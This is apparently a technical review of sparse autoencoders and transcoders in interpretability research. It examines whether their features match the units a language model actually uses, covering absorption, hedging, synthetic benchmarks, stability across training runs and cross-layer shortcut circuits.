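| The label describes the feature | Selected texts that activate it | The label predicts activation on new texts, positive and negative | The label also survives near-misses and counterexamples, and doesn't fit similar features |
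| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, against a relevant baseline | The predictions generalise, with equal supervision for the baseline and checks for confounding and leaked data |
| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Features that are active together, or changes in behaviour without proper controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Tests that vary the meaning of the text, control for reconstruction error and examine other pathways |
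| The feature helps control the model | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Matched baselines, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

The table has no separate row for recoverability. Researchers can measure recoverability on artificial data built from known features, but real language models have no agreed list of features to compare against.

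To show recoverability for a feature labeled "positive sentiment", someone would need to know that the model has a sentiment variable and what that variable looks like. Finding a similar feature in several separately trained dictionaries would be encouraging but would show only that the feature recurs, not that the label is right.

Twenty glowing film reviews that activate the feature are weak evidence of semantic interpretability. The evidence would be stronger if the label "positive sentiment" also predicted activation on reviews the labeller hadn't seen. A harder test would include sarcastic praise, or a negative review that quotes someone else's enthusiasm. It would also check that the label doesn't fit a neighbouring feature for exclamation marks equally well.

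Mechanistic faithfulness concerns what the model does when it judges a review itself. The feature might be active whenever the model answers "positive" but play no part in producing that answer. If suppressing the feature makes the answer less positive, that is better evidence that the feature contributes to it, though an edit can also change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

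Utility is the easiest of the four to demonstrate, but it can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, as an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse shows. Researchers amplified a circuit of sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. They scored it with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100. The score rose from 45.3 to 82.5 with one wording and from 86.4 to 89.4 with another, so reporting only the first result would make the features look about twelve times as helpful as reporting only the second. Across the four wordings they tried, the features added less when the model did better without them, though the experiment doesn't establish that the model's better starting score was the reason.

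The conditional view is the most careful of the three, but it has drawbacks. Strong tests take time and money, so most labels in a dictionary of millions will never be tested this way. Researchers also choose which tests to run and when to stop, so their expectations can bias the testing too.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions.

1. Does good reconstruction find the features the model uses? Supporters think that the cost of leaving things out pushes training towards them. Sceptics expect features like "giraffe", which describe the data in units the model never uses. Artificial cases with known features offer the clearest test.
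2. Does a transcoder compute its output the way the model does? Supporters trust the check at every layer, while sceptics think a single layer leaves enough room for a different mechanism.
3. Do label scores separate true labels from merely convenient ones? If they do, many labels have already passed a serious test. If a random network can score as well as a trained one, a high average score shows much less.
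4. What do interventions establish? All three views can treat them as evidence beyond a set of excerpts. They differ over whether a successful edit reveals the model's normal computation or only shows that the edit works.
5. What changes when training acts on the explanation itself? In a natural language autoencoder, the words have to carry enough information to rebuild the activation, so the complaint that the loss ignores words no longer applies. But text can be good enough for rebuilding an activation without being true as a person would read it.
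6. Can tests guard against the interpreter's own expectations? Supporters need the search for features and the naming of them to be reasonably free of bias. Sceptics think that bias does much of the work.

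## Does good reconstruction find the features the model uses?

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a dictionary splits activations into the features the model uses. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, training favours the sparser one, even if its features aren't the ones the model uses.

### Equal error, different features

Suppose a model uses two features. "Starts with S" adds (1, 0) to the activation when the token starts with S, and "short" adds (0, 1) when the token is the word "short", so the second never occurs without the first. In every 100 tokens, 5 are the word "short" and have the activation (1, 1). Another 20 are other words that start with S, such as "sun", and have (1, 0). The remaining 75 have (0, 0).

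An SAE with two features could use the same two features as the model, so that both fire on "short". Or it could have a merged feature that fires on "short" and writes in the direction (1, 1), while its "starts with S" feature stays off for that word.

| | Model's own features | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "sun" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Active on "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | merged feature only |
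| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active features per 100 tokens | 20 + (2 × 5) = 30 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sum of feature activations per 100 tokens | 20 + (2 × 5) = 30 | 20 + (1.41 × 5) ≈ 27 |

The last row has a 1.41 because each feature writes a direction of length one, while (1, 1) has length √2, or about 1.41. A simple encoder can produce the merged version. Its first feature reads (1, −1), which gives 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short". Its second reads (0, 1.41), which gives 0 on "sun" and 1.41 on "short".

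The merged dictionary has the same error, a lower L0 and a smaller penalty. More data in the same proportions wouldn't change this. Under a hard limit of one active feature per token, only the merged dictionary could rebuild "short" exactly.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) write the recorded activations as a matrix *X* and look for two matrices *H* and *V* such that *X* = *HV*. Each row of *V* is a feature, and *H* holds the strength of every feature on every token. The general problem is that more than one choice of *H* and *V* can give the same *X*. Chen and colleagues prove that their training method recovers the right features, but only for data that follow a particular statistical model of how features occur.

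### Absorption

In the merged dictionary, the feature for "short" partly replaces the feature for "starts with S". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They first produced it in an SAE with four features, using artificial data that also had four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged those two and still recovered the other two.

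They then found the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, and did so fairly well, but it didn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", fired instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S" (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

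Switching features off confirmed this. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the first letter of "short". After the team removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their measure undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases where one absorbing feature dominates and the general feature is completely off.

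Absorption is hard to notice from a label. Every excerpt for feature 6510 may start with S, so "starts with S" looks right. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. A label tested on a random sample of words would still score well. An accurate label would have to list the exceptions, and a labeller who wants a tidy theme has no reason to look for them. The label "short" is also incomplete, because that feature also passes later layers the information that the word starts with S.

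These gaps don't come from anyone's expectations, but they matter most to someone who hopes a feature is a reliable detector. If a feature labelled "deception" is inactive, the model may still be representing deception through a more specific feature, so an auditor can't treat the first feature's inactivity as evidence that deception is absent.

### Hedging

An SAE can also mix features because it has too few of its own. Suppose the dictionary in the example has room for only one feature. If that feature writes (1, 0), it rebuilds the 20 other S-words exactly and misses the second number on each of the 5 occurrences of "short", for a total squared error of 5. If it writes (0.97, 0.23) instead, each of the other S-words has an error of about 0.05 and each "short" has about 0.55. The total falls to

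$$20 \times 0.053 + 5 \times 0.553 \approx 3.8$$

which is the lowest that any single direction can reach here. The feature fires on the same 25 tokens either way, so L0 doesn't change.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained a one-feature SAE on features with these frequencies and got nearly the same mixture, with the second component about a quarter the size of the first. They call this hedging. The squared error causes it, whereas the preference for sparsity causes absorption. An ordinary correlation between features can be enough for hedging, even if neither feature implies the other. If the features are negatively correlated, the SAE mixes in a negative amount of the one it has no latent for.

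Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had been standing in for the new ones, they should now lose some of the new features' directions. This happened at every width from 128 to 65,536 features, most strongly at 4,096 or below. In one case the team added a single feature, which learned to respond to CSS files in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking CSS files.

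A label can correctly describe when a hedged feature fires but miss part of what the feature adds to the activation. For example, someone who amplifies "starts with S" would also push the model slightly towards "short". Making the dictionary wider reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. The Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption by making its first few features rebuild the activation on their own, but those features then form a narrow dictionary and hedge more. Chanin and colleagues found a weighting that nearly cancelled the two problems on artificial data, but they don't expect one weighting to work for every feature in a language model.

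### A test with known features

Absorption and hedging show that reconstruction can go wrong. To measure how often it does, researchers need data whose features they already know. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built such data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. The paper gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, both of which a researcher working with a real model would have to guess.

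They tested four designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the Matryoshka SAE. TopK, as in Gao and colleagues' work, keeps a fixed number of features active on each token. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match in the dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because a strict limit on every token leaves less room for alternative solutions.

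In real models, some features are far more common than others. In a second version of the test, the most common features occurred about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all recovered features were among the most common.

So few features can explain so much of the variance because some features occur far more often than others. The frequencies in this test imply that the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. The most common feature appears about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, so leaving it out adds about 20,000 times as much reconstruction error. Explained variance therefore depends very little on whether rare features are recovered.

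The test is easier for SAEs than a real model would be in some ways. The data consist of sparse directions, so the superposition hypothesis is true of them, and the SAEs have the right size and sparsity. The features also occur independently, which removes the main cause of absorption and hedging.

But the test also has unusually many active features for its 100 dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features add noise of about 0.45 to the reading of any other feature. By a rough calculation, several dozen inactive features will then look as strong as a typical active one on any given token. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had 80 to 320 active features in 2,304 dimensions. If the model itself has about as many active features and their directions are random, the noise would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

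Some of the failure may also come from the encoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a single linear map needs far more dimensions to recover features than a method that searches for the best sparse combination. An SAE's encoder is a single linear map followed by a simple cut-off. The test therefore proves that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, but its 7 to 9% figure is not an estimate for real models.

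Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a larger benchmark of more realistic artificial data whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. They again found that an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding good features. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which has a more flexible encoder, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping directions, without learning the true features.

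### The choice of sparsity

TopK's good result depended on how many features it kept active on each token. Lamsiyah and colleagues report figures from a 2026 version of Chen and colleagues' work, which used artificial data with 128 known features and counted a feature as recovered at a similarity of 0.9. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 active on each token and 23.4% when it kept 50. Chen and colleagues' own method, which adjusts groups of features to fire at chosen frequencies, recovered 100% when those frequencies covered the true range and 3.9% when they did not cover it.

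Reconstruction error can't identify the right limit on active features in a real model, because allowing more of them generally lowers the error whether or not the features improve. *Sparse but Wrong* reports that an SAE mixes correlated features when L0, the number of active features, is too low, and that it also produces mixtures when L0 is too high. The paper proposes a separate measure for choosing L0, which found the correct value on artificial data. On language models, the measure pointed to the L0 at which single features worked best as classifiers. This is encouraging, although a feature can be a good classifier without being one the model uses.

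A higher limit on active features can also make labels less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. Fairly rare features in GPT-2 SAEs did so 64.5% of the time with 32 active features but 49.7% with 128, even though reconstruction improved. Many of these features were barely in the top *k*, so a small change in wording was enough for another feature to displace them. Some may track wording rather than meaning and should stop firing, but a feature labeled "complaint about a delay" should still fire on a paraphrase.

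### Different starting points, different features

If reconstruction led to the model's own features, SAEs that start from different random weights should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had about 33,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by reading direction and matching by writing direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

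The two SAEs shared 42% of their features by this rule. For larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and a higher limit on active features reduced it. SAEs with the original ReLU and penalty design shared more features than TopK SAEs did.

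Some unmatched features had very good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

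Later work makes the disagreement look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a close match. They compared only writing directions, which is an easier standard to meet than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

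Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features fire less often. Labels for unstable features also tended to describe spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features.

Unstable features still reflect something real about the activations. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the space. This is possible because different sets of directions can describe the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.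 If real unstable features arise in the same way, the region may be a property of the model, even though its division into features, and therefore their labels, depends on the training run.

More training doesn't fully remove the problem. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the larger one's reconstruction, but only 2% of the features matched, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. A team that stops training when reconstruction error levels off may therefore be labelling features that would change with more data.

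Researchers may not always need to train many SAEs to find the unstable features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used six statistics from a single run to predict which features would reappear in other runs. The statistics separated stable from unstable features with a score of 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. A labeller could use these predictions to decide which features to treat with caution. *Aligned Training* (2026) shows that changing the training can also improve agreement between runs, but agreement is meaningful only if the runs are independent. The same paper attributes the apparent stability of an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, to shared starting weights.

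Even when training runs genuinely agree on a feature, that doesn't prove that the model uses it. In the example with "short", the merged dictionary has the smallest penalty of any that rebuilds the activations exactly, so every successful run could arrive at it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features under four conditions. One condition is that all the best-scoring dictionaries contain the same features, but it doesn't require the model to use them.

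Stability helps answer the worry that features merely reflect patterns in the text. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so the trained model's stable features must depend on something the model learned. They could still be like the "giraffe" feature in the animal drawer thought experiment, a recurring combination that the model never uses as a unit. On the evidence so far, labels are most trustworthy for common, stable features that overlap little in meaning with others, and least trustworthy for rare features and for the boundary between a general feature and a more specific one.

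### Training on the model's output

Another approach is to change what the SAE has to preserve. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, worried that ordinary SAEs spend features on patterns in the data that hardly affect what the model does. In their method, the SAE's output replaces the original activation, and the rest of the model runs as usual. The loss compares the resulting predictions $\hat{y}$ with the original predictions $y$:

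$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The model's own weights stay fixed. Reproducing parts of the activation that later layers ignore no longer reduces the SAE's loss.

In GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs captured what affects the predictions with far fewer active features. Braun and colleagues compared two SAEs that each raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.145. The ordinary one needed 69 active features per token, and the end-to-end one needed 28. With the same number of active features, end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% as much extra loss. An ordinary SAE must therefore use some of its features on content that has little effect on the output.

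Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Matching the output made activations in later layers differ much more from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, so the model may have been reaching similar predictions through different computations. Olah illustrated this weakness with his two sorting methods. The features also varied between random starts.

Braun and colleagues reduced the first of these problems by adding the reconstruction error at every later layer to the loss. This version used 37 active features per token and raised the prediction loss by only 0.125. Activations in later layers were much closer to the originals, and the features were at least as easy to interpret as those of an ordinary SAE. It also left out a direction that the ordinary SAE had reproduced accurately, though that direction had little effect on the model's output.

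End-to-end training gives a researcher better reason to think that a labelled feature matters to the model's predictions, but it doesn't remove the incentive to merge features. Both dictionaries in the "short" example rebuild the activation exactly, so they produce the same activations in every later layer and the same predictions, and the sparsity penalty is still lower for the merged one.

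## Does a transcoder compute its output the way the model does?

The label on a transcoder feature makes a larger claim than the label on an SAE feature, because it describes a step in a computation. Dunefsky and colleagues designed transcoders so that researchers could make general claims about such steps. When one transcoder feature feeds directly into another in a later layer, its contribution to the later feature is

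$$z\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{e})$$

where $z$ is the earlier feature's activation, **d** is the direction it writes and **e** is the direction the later feature reads. The product of **d** and **e** depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. A researcher can compute it once and conclude, for instance, that a feature for Polish surnames always pushes a certain later feature up.

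This conclusion is true of the transcoder, but it is true of the model only if the transcoder computes its output the same way. Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term of the training loss the "faithfulness loss", but it only compares the transcoder's output with the MLP's. Matching the model at every layer rules out many false mechanisms, though Olah built an example of a false mechanism that fits inside a single layer.

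### A memorised input

The model in the example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two units for each number:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

One unit passes positive numbers through, and the other flips the sign of negative ones. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these units, so here the objective finds the true mechanism.

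Olah then made some of the training inputs identical. The repeated input, **p**, starts with three 1s and is zero everywhere else. The model has no unit for **p** and handles the three 1s separately, with three units. The transcoder, however, learned a feature that responds to **p** as a whole and writes all of **p** at once. With simple weights, such a feature adds

$$\mathbf{p}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$$

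to the output. On **p** the sum is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the output is exactly right. On other inputs the sum rarely exceeds 2, so the feature is nearly always off.

This feature is worth having only because of the sparsity penalty. It replaces three active features with one, so if **p** makes up 5% of the data, as in one of Olah's runs, there are 10 fewer active features in every 100 inputs. Across many runs, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often **p** appeared and how strong the sparsity pressure was.

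The three original features also have to stay off when **p** appears, and Olah found that they had rotated to do so. A feature for the first number could compute $x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3$ instead of $x_1$, which gives 0 on **p**. It would then depend on two numbers that should be irrelevant to it. If all three features changed in this way, the input (1, 1, 0) would produce (½, ½, 0), while the model produces (1, 1, 0). This error adds little to the loss if two of these numbers are rarely large together.

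A labeller looking at the inputs that activate the new feature would see **p** and almost nothing else. The label "the pattern **p**" would predict the feature's activity almost perfectly but would still be wrong about the model. In text, **p** might be a licence or a cookie notice that appears thousands of times in the training data. Real models probably do memorise some passages, as Olah points out, and a feature for one of those would be correct, but the excerpts that activate it would look the same as those for an incorrect feature.

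### Comparing responses as well as outputs

Although the model and the transcoder give the same output on **p**, they respond differently to small changes in it. If the first number goes up slightly, the model raises the first output and leaves the other two alone. The memorising feature raises all three. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which output *i* changes with input *j*. For the first three numbers at **p**, the two Jacobians are

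$$J_{\text{model}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad J_{\text{transcoder}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Six entries differ by 1 here, so this penalty is 6. Different weights for the memorising feature could reduce it to 2 but no lower, because one active feature has only one reading direction and one writing direction, and three independent responses need at least three features. The three original features have a penalty of 0, so the saving from using one feature now comes with a penalty of at least 2.

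Comparing the full table would take a lot of computation for a language model, where each side can have thousands of entries. A faster method picks a random direction, works out how the MLP and the transcoder would each respond to a small push in that direction, and penalises the difference. Averaged over many directions, this penalty matches the full-table penalty up to a constant. In the toy model it removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

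A transcoder can reduce the penalty for Jacobian mismatch without becoming more faithful. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but its steep response can make the transcoder's Jacobian appear to match the model's. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features reduces the advantage of using such features.

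Because of superposition, a perfect match between transcoder and model may not be desirable. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects one strong pattern of response from the feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other uses. The weak patterns are interference, which a transcoder would reproduce if it matched the model perfectly. Researchers therefore have to decide how much mismatch to allow, and a preference for tidy features could influence that decision.

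Olah presents all of this as preliminary, with low confidence. The example proves that a transcoder can go wrong within one layer, but it can't show how often this happens in practice.

### Skipping a step between layers

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong between layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small model whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR means that the two values differ. The first layer has four neurons:

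$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)\qquad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1)\qquad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, then *e* is 1 and *f* is 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, both are 0. So *e* + *f* is 1 exactly when *a* and *b* differ, and *g* + *h* does the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

It gives 1 only if both pairs differ.

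The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features at each layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers perfectly with eight features, all of which read the input to the first layer. No second-layer feature was ever active. Four of the eight respond to the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and each writes both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel that XOR's intermediate values.

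This is a lookup table, and it gives a false picture of how the model works. The model's final answer depends on *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and cutting the connection between the layers makes that answer impossible to compute, but the same cut would change nothing in the transcoder. Separate transcoders trained for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only the four intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

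The penalty does little to discourage the shortcut because the first-layer features have to be active anyway. If the penalty only counts active features, writing to another layer adds nothing to it. Some versions also penalize the length of what a feature writes, but they measure that length after joining all the feature's writing directions into one vector. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers then adds √4 = 2 to the penalty, whereas four separate features, each writing with length 1 to one layer, would add 4.

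Ameisen and colleagues let features write to many layers because the same feature often persists through several layers, and representing it once makes a circuit much easier to read. This summary is fair when the later layers only reinforce what an earlier one wrote, but misleading when a later layer reads an earlier result and computes something new from it. The training loss doesn't distinguish between these cases.

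The toy model makes the shortcut unusually easy because it has fewer possible inputs than the dictionary has features. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the same design would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table would need an entry for each of 1,024 true combinations. Language is too varied for a complete lookup table, but shortcuts for common phrases are still possible.

The evidence from language models is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, features were traced to the model's top prediction on a few dozen prompts. Nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder, but it built up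 steadily across layers with single-layer transcoders. Different teams trained the two kinds of Gemma transcoder, so some of that difference may not come from the cross-layer design.

Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders can give very different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In single-layer transcoders, two groups of features appear to combine to produce this prediction, one for forms of the word "sell" and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also fired on 11 of 20 newly written lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control texts. The cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the verb features. Its features connect mostly to the individual words of the prompt, so the prediction looks like pure recall. The researchers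 accept that the cross-layer explanation could be correct here, and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the single-layer transcoders.

One reader objected that a false mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for inputs on which the toy transcoder fails. The researchers replied that two methods can agree on every input and still be different, as repeated addition and long multiplication are. Both sides have a point, but in the toy model the two mechanisms already lead to different predictions about what happens if someone cuts the connection between the layers. Another reader noted that a single layer could compute the whole function. The researchers answered that their model uses two, and that a transcoder is supposed to reveal this. The same reader thought the licence example might be just one missed feature.

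The researchers' preferred remedy for the shortcut was to penalize each layer's writing direction separately, so that writing to four layers would incur a penalty of 4. The most useful objection came from a reader who had already tried this on the Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. That reader's penalty levelled off for strongly active features, so writing to extra layers may have added little to it. Either way, the explanation for the shortcut is less certain than its existence.

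A label on a cross-layer feature can therefore correctly describe when the feature fires even if the circuit around it is wrong. In particular, the absence of an intermediate feature from the circuit is poor evidence that the model skipped that step. This seriously limits the use of these circuits for finding out whether a model computed an answer or had memorized it.

### A language model with known units

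Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model whose true units are easier to identify. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Exactly eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire on any token, so the MLP's output is always a sum of eight known directions. The neurons are also easy to interpret. One responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

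The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. For each neuron, they found the feature whose writing direction was most similar to the neuron's. The cosine similarity averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 0.010 versus 0.038, on a scale where 1 is about as bad as predicting nothing.

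This is good evidence that predicting an MLP's output from its input constrains the features more than copying the output does. The transcoder had the advantage of being built like the MLP, but it still did better when the team changed its sparsity or its rule for choosing active features, so the resemblance can't be the whole explanation. Judging the features by readability would probably not have revealed the gap. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

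The transcoder's computation was still far from the model's. The average cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, even with an error of only 1% and settings that nobody could know for an ordinary model. The average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, so it could include many near-perfect matches and many failures.

### Features that match single neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for known units in ordinary models by comparing transcoder features with the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. In the models they studied, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign corresponds to roughly one direction in the input, so they treated every neuron as two units. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions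 each had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test, with those of the same neuron.

They found such features in all 13 of the public transcoders they examined, which cover Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of all feature activations. With the stricter threshold, their share of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, ranged from 14% to 59%. Neuron features were usually less common in early layers.

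This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of transcoders, because many features end up matching a real component of the model even though the training loss has no term for neurons and the features start from random directions. A transcoder with about 260,000 features had a match for 93% of the neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. But a researcher can read the neurons directly from the model without training anything, so Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what the transcoder adds.

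They built an alternative to the transcoder by keeping only the most active neurons on each token, setting the rest to zero, and passing the result through one trained linear map. They then measured each substitute's reconstruction error and how far the model's predictions moved when it replaced the real MLPs. Transcoders had much lower reconstruction error, but the neuron-based substitute kept the predictions closer to the original. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore has little effect on the model's behaviour, as Braun and colleagues also found for SAEs.

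This is a less fair comparison of neurons with features, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to preserve the model's predictions, and the usual transcoder loss has no such term. Without the map, the neurons did badly on both measures in Gemma 3 4B. Transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, also gave more complete circuits than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active on each token.

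A label on a neuron feature at least refers to something in the model, but it may cover only part of what the neuron does, because the typical neuron feature in one layer fired about a third as often as its neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how coherent neurons are by showing a language model ten excerpts from each of two units and asking which unit another excerpt came from. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the excerpts activated their units strongly, but clearly worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations. A label such as "apology" may therefore describe a neuron's strongest activations well but fit the rest poorly.

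Neurons may also be the wrong units for features to match. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each ordinary neuron became a mixture of about 150 sparse ones, and one ordinary neuron combined body parts with expressions of time. If real MLPs are compressed in a similar way, a feature that matches a neuron accurately describes how the model computes but still mixes several ideas.

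### Features that match no neuron

Most features in a transcoder's dictionary don't match any neuron, and the case for labelling them as steps in the computation is much weaker than for those that do. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, as in Olah's proposal, but as a test rather than as part of training. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was the same when they used only the features that match neurons, and about 0.05 when they used only the rest. Other late layers and larger Gemma models showed a similar pattern.

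A few dozen active features can't reproduce the responses of thousands of neurons, which makes the figure of 0.3 less damning. A small set of the most active neurons did only 0.1 to 0.2 better. The gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is more informative. A feature that faithfully combined four neurons should match the Jacobian about as well as a feature for one neuron, provided all four were active and their directions were nearly at right angles. Most of the unmatched features apparently aren't combinations of this kind.

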